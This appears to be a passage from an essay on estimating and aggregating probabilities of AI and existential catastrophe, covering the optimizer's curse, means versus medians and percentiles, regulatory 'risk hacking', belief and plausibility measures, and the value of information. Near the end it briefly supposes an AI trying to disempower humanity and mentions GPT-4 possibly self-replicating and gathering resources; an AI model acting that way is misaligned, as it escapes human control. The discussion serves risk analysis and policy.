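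*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, a blog post by titotal (2026), simulated the effect for threats to human existence. Each run had 100 threats, all with a true risk of at least one in 10 million. The chance that a threat's true risk exceeded a given level fell tenfold for every tenfold rise in that level. A simulated analyst's estimate for each threat was the true risk multiplied by a random error with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about two thirds of the estimates were within a factor of 100 of the truth. The simulation capped estimates at 100%, and the analyst then picked the threat with the highest estimate.

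Over several thousand runs, the top threat typically appeared to have a risk of about one in 100, but its true risk was about one in a million. The median overstatement was a factor of 60,000.

Most of that factor follows from the number of threats and the spread of the errors. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above the middle. If each standard deviation of error is two orders of magnitude, that makes five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. The simulated factor is somewhat lower because the top threat ranks first partly because its true risk is high. With ten threats, the overstatement falls to a factor of about 1,000, and with 1,000 threats it rises to about a million. Each extra order of magnitude in the standard deviation of the errors multiplies the overstatement by roughly 100. Even if the analyst underestimated the threats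 by a factor of 1,000 on average, the top estimate would still be about ten times too high.

One reader objected that these inputs produce the result by themselves. The true risks in the model mostly lie within a factor of 100 of each other, while the estimates range over about eight orders of magnitude, so the ranking is nearly all noise. In reply, titotal spread the true risks more widely and cut the standard deviation of the errors to 1.5 orders of magnitude. The median overstatement was then hundreds of times smaller than the headline figure, but it was still more than a factor of 100, which is a serious error.

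Another reader pointed out that the model almost rules out a threat that really is likely to be fatal. Under its assumptions, only one threat in 100,000 has a true risk of 1% or more, and the chance that any of the 100 threats does is about 0.1%. Someone who accepts this should distrust a p(doom) of 10% whatever the arguments for it. But the simulation provides no evidence for the assumption, and titotal names the distribution of true risks as the most likely weak point. Also, an estimate can't exceed 100%, so a risk can be overstated by a factor of 50,000 only if its true value is below 0.002%.

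The curse doesn't apply if each estimate is the mean of a distribution that combines the evidence with a sound prior, because the prior has already pulled extreme values down. titotal found no sign that people who estimate existential risks make this correction explicitly, though some may do it informally. Debate might also remove errors, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate in the tournament didn't materially change either side's views.

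People who give only a p(doom) haven't ranked AI against other risks, but titotal argues that they are asked about AI rather than supervolcanoes because earlier writers ranked AI highly, and that they may have inherited those writers' errors. A critic replied that several people had identified the danger independently, often before anyone put numbers on it, and that later evidence about AI systems has strengthened the case. If the critic is right, the estimates have been tested since the original ranking, and the correction for inherited errors should be much smaller.

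The simulation also bears on the choice between the mean and the median. It multiplies each true risk by a lognormal error with a median of 1, so an unranked estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the mean error is about 40,000 before estimates are capped at 100%. If the spread in a survey came entirely from errors like these around one true risk, the median answer would be close to that risk and the mean would be far too high. Averaging the answers makes sense if they represent different risks that an observer finds credible. A histogram of the answers can't show which case applies.

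A higher estimate can indicate lower risk when some estimates are noisier than others. In another simulation, errors had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude for 50 "grounded" threats and two for 50 "speculative" threats. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was actually about a quarter as dangerous. One reader noted that picking the highest estimate is still best when all the estimates are equally noisy, but not necessarily when the noise varies.

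### Where the median goes wrong

The median is steady under resampling because it leaves out information about how high the larger estimates are. Suppose an analyst has 51% credence in a risk of 0.01% and 49% credence in a risk of 0.02%. New evidence that raised the higher figure to 90% would move the mean from 0.015% to 44% but leave the median at 0.01%.

When the median does move, it can jump, as in the earlier example where the majority shifted from sceptics to concerned respondents.

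The median also depends on differences between tiny risks that nobody can measure. In the example with 95% credence in a safe world, changing the risk in that world from one in 10,000 to one in a million cuts the median by a factor of 100 and leaves the mean at 1.5%. Lowering the bottom of a log-uniform range has a similar effect. The 600,000-fold drop in the public survey was also in the median, which can therefore vary enormously with the wording of the question even when it barely varies between samples.

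### Checks an analyst can run

A simple check is to calculate how much of the mean comes from the top 5% of the credence. In a simulation, the analyst can sort the draws, add up the highest 5% and divide by the total of all the draws. If the share is 20%, the mean reflects most of the distribution. If it is 90%, the analyst should put most of the effort into defending the estimates in the top 5%, and publish the reasons for those estimates alongside the mean.

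Another check is to change the shape of the tail while keeping the rest of the distribution fixed. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that the risk is below 1%, with an average of 0.1% across that part of the distribution. The remaining 5% could be spread in many ways over risks of 1% or more.

| Top 5% of the credence | Mean | Share of the mean from the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All at a risk of 1% | 0.15% | 34% |
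| Log-uniform from 1% to 10% | 0.29% | 67% |
| Log-uniform from 1% to 100% | 1.2% | 92% |
| All at certain catastrophe | 5.1% | 98% |

The median and 95th percentile are the same in every row. The two middle rows both describe reasonable beliefs, but their means differ by a factor of four. An analyst whose conclusion holds for both can state it with some confidence. If the limit is 0.5%, the conclusion depends on whether risks above 10% are credible, and the analyst should say so.

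Rerunning a simulation with different random numbers shows how much of the result is noise. If the mean changes noticeably, the analyst can increase the number of draws, or take extra draws from the upper tail and give each one less weight. The equivalent check for a survey is to remove the highest answer and recalculate the mean. Removing one answer of 95% from the 59 at the Summit on Existential Security lowers the mean from 34% to about 33%, so no single answer has much effect on it. In the group of 100 with one answer of 50%, removing that answer cuts the mean from 0.6% to 0.1%.

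Surveys should separately test how the question's format affects the estimates. They can randomly assign people to answer in percentages or as "1 in X", give both groups the same examples, and report both sets of results. If the two results fall on opposite sides of a limit, recruiting more respondents won't resolve the disagreement.

Finally, the analyst can work backwards from the limit to the credence that would just reach it. If the bad scenario carries a risk of $h$, the other carries a risk of $l$, and the limit is $t$, the break-even credence in the bad scenario is

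$$\frac{t - l}{h - l}.$$

If the risk is 30% in the bad scenario and 0.01% in the other, the mean reaches a 2% limit when the credence in the bad scenario is 6.6%, as found earlier. With a limit of 0.1%, the break-even credence is only 0.3%, so an analyst who can't decide between a credence of 2% and one of 10% can still be sure that the mean is above the limit.

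## What the mean, the median and an upper percentile each tell a decision-maker

An analyst who has run these checks still has to choose which statistic to act on, and the choice depends on the decision. The mean is the overall chance of the catastrophe. The median shows whether the risk is more likely to be above or below a given limit. Acting on an upper percentile guards against having underestimated the risk.

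### The odds on a single event

A reader of Bates's essay tested different averages with two coins. Someone flips a fair coin, A, to select a second coin, B. B has a 99% chance of landing heads if A lands heads, and a 1% chance if A lands tails. Before either flip, the probability that B lands heads is the mean of 99% and 1%, or 50%, because nothing in the set-up favours heads over tails. The geometric mean is 9.9% for heads and also 9.9% for tails, so the probabilities of the only two possible outcomes would add up to less than 20%.

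The geometric mean of odds gives the right answer here, 50%, only because the two cases mirror each other. The odds of heads are 99 for one version of B and 1/99 for the other, which multiply to 1. If a ticket wins only when B and a third, fair coin both land heads, the chance of winning is either 49.5% or 0.5%. The mean is then 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 6.6%.

If a win pays 80 dollars and a loss costs 20, the ticket is worth having whenever the chance of winning is above 20%. Someone using the mean would take it, and someone using the geometric mean of odds would refuse. In 1,000 rounds, with A flipped again each time, about 250 tickets would win. The wins would pay 20,000 dollars and the losses would cost 15,000, so refusing is a mistake.

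The median is no help with coin B, since any number from 1% to 99% has half of the credence on each side.

In *Uncertainty about Probability*, Howard (1988) treats an unknown probability as a number that you would adopt as your own if somebody told you what it was. Howard argues that until you know it, logical consistency requires you to use the mean of its possible values as your probability of a single occurrence. The argument is general, and Howard's example is the failure of nuclear power plants.

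As the example of two ventures showed, the mean isn't enough when the same unknown risk applies more than once. If coin B lands heads, it almost certainly favours heads, and the chance of heads on its next flip rises from 50% to 98%. Howard shows that one failure in a group of nuclear plants can likewise significantly raise the probability that a second plant will fail, even if that probability was low before. For the analyst who found five risks from 0.001% to 10% equally credible, one catastrophe would raise the probability of catastrophe in the next comparable venture from 2.2% to 9.1%.

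Another worry is that the mean gives too much influence to remote possibilities. Häggström considers an AI release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, or 8,000 expected deaths. The expected loss rises to ten billion lives if we count the $10^{16}$ people who the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates might live in future. Häggström thinks the 8,000 deaths deserve very serious weight, but he won't call the release forbidden on that calculation alone, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

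This is a good reason to be careful with a mean of one in a million, which might come entirely from a one-in-a-million credence in certain doom. But it doesn't make some other statistic the probability of the event, and it is a weak objection to the means in most of the surveys discussed earlier, which are several percent or more.

### Safe worlds and dangerous worlds

Bates also objected to averages because we live in only one world. If that world is either quite safe or very dangerous, the average of the two describes neither. Bates compared this to a clothes shop that wouldn't sell any trousers if it stocked them with 1.97 legs, the average number per person when some people have one leg or none.

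Bates also quoted an example from *SSC Journal Club* (2018), Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post about the Fermi paradox paper. God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The expected number is five billion, but Alexander concludes that "in this case the mean is meaningless", since the coin may have landed tails and nobody should be surprised to see an empty sky.

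The mean *number* of civilisations is a bad guide to whether there are any. But the probability that there are some is 50%, which is also a mean, the average of 100% if the coin landed heads and 0% if it landed tails. The comparison with the Fermi paradox fails because p(doom) is a probability, not a count.

Suppose a government gives 10% credence to a dangerous world, where AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and 90% to a safe world, where the chance is zero. The mean risk is 5%. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 units, doing nothing has an expected loss of 5 units. Precautions that remove the risk and cost 4 units are therefore worth taking, even though there is a 90% chance that they are unnecessary. The median risk is zero, so a government that relied on it would do nothing.

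Bates's objection applies more strongly to the design of precautions. A ban that covers only half of the developers, for example, might cost 2 and prevent nothing in the dangerous world. Its expected cost would then be 7, which is worse than either full precautions or none. A government that chooses a moderate response because 5% looks like a moderate risk is choosing a policy that suits neither world. It can avoid this by working out what each option would cost in each world and then averaging the costs. Bates recommended planning for the two worlds separately. In a dangerous world, people might give up much of AI's economic benefit for safety, while in a safe one they could treat AI risk as they now treat natural pandemics, with little preparation and a large response if something happens.

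The division into worlds is also less natural than it looks. The reader who proposed the two coins pointed out that a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball from a series of urns can be split up in many ways:

| First stage | Risk at the second stage | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 9.9% or 10.1% | 10% |
| 50% and 50% | 1% or 19% | 10% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.1% or 99.1% | 10% |

The first and last rows could describe the same 10%, although the first looks like a steady, well-understood risk and the last looks like a choice between a safe world and a dangerous one. Which split is useful depends on what a decision-maker can change. If a quarter of experts think aligned AI will be easy to build and three quarters think it nearly impossible, the difficulty may be a fixed fact about the technology, and alignment work would then change little in either case. Or the difficulty may depend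 on who builds the systems. Well-funded developers with alignment teams might succeed easily where others would fail, and policy can influence who the developers are. In that case, whether we live in a low-risk world depends partly on what people do, and a high credence in such a world is no argument against working on the problem.

### From the median to an upper percentile

Someone who only has to say whether the risk is above or below a limit will be right most often by comparing the median with that limit. In the government's case, the answer "below 2%" has a 90% chance of being correct. If the two possible errors are equally bad, this is also the best rule for deciding.

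They seldom do cost the same. Let $A$ be the cost of forbidding an activity whose risk is tolerable, $B$ the cost of permitting one whose risk is intolerable, and $q$ the credence that the risk is above the limit. Permitting has an expected cost of $qB$ and forbidding has one of $(1-q)A$, so forbidding is better when

$$q > \frac{A}{A+B}.$$

If wrongly permitting and wrongly forbidding are equally bad, the rule is to compare the median with the limit. If wrongly permitting is nine times as bad, the rule is to compare the 90th percentile, and if it is 19 times as bad, the 95th. An upper percentile is therefore a sensible choice for someone who fears underestimating the risk more than overestimating it, but which percentile to use depends on a judgement about how much worse wrongly permitting is.

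Häggström argues for the common view that developers should have to show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small. One way to make that demand precise is to require the 95th percentile of the risk estimate to be below a limit. A developer who is only 60% sure that the risk is below the limit would then fail.

The choice of percentile affects the result so much that nobody with a stake in the result should make that choice after seeing the distribution. In the government's distribution, the 85th percentile is zero and the 95th is 50%, and a company could call either of them cautious. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that using a high percentile of a harm's probability errs towards caution and using a low one errs towards less regulation. They call it "risk hacking" when a company chooses whichever interpretation of risk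 suits it. The Act may allow this because it leaves much of the assessment to those who provide or deploy the systems. A company could even collect little data on harm, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. This would make such choices visible, but a regulator would still have to decide which estimate counts.

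An upper percentile can also be lower than the mean, and therefore less cautious. For a lognormal distribution far below 100%, the mean exceeds the 90th percentile once the 90% range spans a factor of about 4,600, and the 95th once it spans a factor of about 50,000. A log-uniform range would have to cover 39 orders of magnitude before its mean passed the 95th percentile, so whether the mean exceeds an upper percentile depends heavily on the shape of the tail.

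A regulator who checks AI releases one at a time against a limit on the 95th percentile of risk could approve a set of releases whose combined risk far exceeds that limit. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a project carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and otherwise it carries none. Its mean risk is 1.2%, but its 95th percentile is zero, so it would meet any limit on that percentile. With ten such projects whose risks are independent, there is a 5.8% chance that at least two are dangerous, so the 95th percentile of their combined risk is 51%. Their combined mean is 11%, close to ten times the mean of one project.

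Comparing the median or the upper percentile with a limit makes no distinction between risks above that limit. With a 2% limit, the formula above assigns the same loss $B$ to permitting a risk of 2.1% or 90%. That might suit a regulator whose main concern is whether a company broke a rule. If the loss comes from the catastrophe itself, the expected loss is proportional to the risk, so its average over the possible risks depends only on the mean.

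Safety regulations differ in the statistics they use. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares mean estimates of risk with its safety goals. Other rules specify a confidence level. For nuclear waste disposal, eCFR's *Results of compliance assessments* requires at least 95% statistical confidence that both the mean and the median of the estimated radiation doses meet the limits. That confidence level concerns the error from running a finite number of simulations, so meeting it doesn't make it 95% certain that the true dose is below the limit.

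### Reporting belief and plausibility instead

Some critics think that no single probability can describe this kind of uncertainty. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2018), a review of doubts about the standard theory of rational belief, opens with two urns of black and white balls. Half of the balls in one urn are black, and the proportion in the other is unknown. Many people would put the chance of drawing black at 50% for both but prefer to bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains that preference, because the chance of black in the unknown urn would have to be below 50% when they bet on black and above 50% when they bet on white.

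Defenders of the mean reply that this preference can cost money. Suppose a ticket pays 100 dollars if a given colour is drawn from the unknown urn, and a bettor values it at 40 dollars for either colour. The bettor would sell one ticket on each colour for 80 dollars in total, then owe 100 dollars whichever colour is drawn. The bettor can avoid this loss by buying such a ticket only at 40 dollars or less and selling it only at 60 or more, but that requires two numbers for one event.

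Lohn also proposes two numbers, Belief and Plausibility. They come from three weights that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is the first weight and Plausibility is everything except the second, which gives the 1/6 and 4/6 mentioned earlier. Lohn calculates the probability by leaving out the ignorance and dividing the first weight by the sum of the first two:

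$$\frac{1/6}{1/6 + 2/6} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

In the earlier example of a stated 25%, the weights are 25%, 75% and zero under complete confidence, and 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6% under almost total ignorance. Plausibility is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. Lohn finds weights under which the sceptics and the concerned forecasters have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, although their probabilities are 0.1% and 25%. The sceptics would be 49.95% certain that there will be no catastrophe and the concerned group only 0.15% certain, so they would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. Nobody asked either group for these weights, so this is only a possibility, but it would be worth checking because a survey of probabilities can't detect it.

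Belief and Plausibility can give opposite answers when compared with the same limit. If we would accept at most a 25% chance of a star, the Belief of 17% passes and the Plausibility of 67% fails. For the expert with 99.6% ignorance, the two answers differ at any limit between 0.1% and 99.7%. That range includes Aaronson's 2% but not Russell's far stricter limit. A rule based on Plausibility would forbid almost anything poorly understood that a rule based on Belief would permit.

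To reach a single verdict, the decision-maker must decide how much of the ignorance to count towards catastrophe. Dividing it in proportion to the evidence gives back the 25%. Dividing it equally gives 49.9%. Counting 1.9% of it is enough to reach Aaronson's 2% limit. Any such division turns the weights back into a single probability, so the comparison no longer includes the separate measure of ignorance that was the reason for using them.

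Combining experts' estimates requires further choices. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If each expert assigns the remaining weight to ignorance, their estimates don't conflict, and the combined Belief is $1 - 0.85 \times 0.80$, or 32%, with a Plausibility of 100%.

If the experts put the rest of their weight on there being no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.03, agree on safety with 0.68, and conflict with 0.29. Dempster's rule, a standard method, discards the conflict and rescales what remains, so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the limit on acceptable risk is 10%, the decision could depend on which rule is used, much as it can depend on the choice between a mean and a median.

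Lohn acknowledges that the different rules can produce strange results, and that analysts have had less practice estimating these quantities than probabilities. The brief recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against. The answers won't settle whether to permit something today, but a wide gap between Belief and Plausibility is a reason to look for more evidence before deciding.

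### Finding out which world it is

The government in the earlier example, which gives 10% credence to a dangerous world with a 50% risk, can also calculate how much more evidence is worth. Without further information, its best option is full precautions, at a cost of 4. If it could learn for certain which world it was in, it would take precautions only in the dangerous one, at an average cost of 0.4. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 3.6 for that information, nearly as much as the precautions cost.

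A second government is certain that the risk is 5%. It has the same mean and should make the same decision, but it should pay nothing for further information about the risk, because it has nothing to learn. The value of information depends on the spread of the distribution, which the mean doesn't show, and on how close the decision is. In this example, the value peaks when precautions cost about 5 and falls to zero when they cost 50 or more, because then they wouldn't be worth taking even in the dangerous world.

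Real evidence is rarely conclusive. A research programme might recognise a dangerous world 80% of the time and raise a false alarm in 10% of safe ones. The government should then take precautions after an alarm, when the mean risk is 24%, but not otherwise, when it is 1.2%. The precautions cost 0.68 on average, and the dangers that the research misses add 1.0, for a total of 1.68. That is 2.3 less than the original cost of 4, so the research is worth funding if it costs less than 2.3, including the cost of waiting for it.

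Bates, who wanted funders to pay for this kind of research, looked for the question that would best separate safe worlds from dangerous ones. In the simulation, it was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to disempower humanity. This is a reasonable place to start, but because the simulation drew on survey answers, it only shows which opinion best predicts a low overall estimate. Finding out whether people could actually contain such an AI would be much harder.

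Decision-makers sometimes act before a risk has been fully studied. Häggström recalls that some physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but their report called further work "highly desirable". The first test had already gone ahead in July 1945, with the question still open. The atmosphere could not have ignited, and more research could have established that before the test.

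Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 release of GPT-4. The company's technical report concluded that the model probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources on its own, but OpenAI released it even though the report said that fully characterising these risks would take more research. Unlike the physicists' question, the question of whether a model has these abilities has to be asked again for each more capable model, so an answer for GPT-4 would have been less useful for later decisions.
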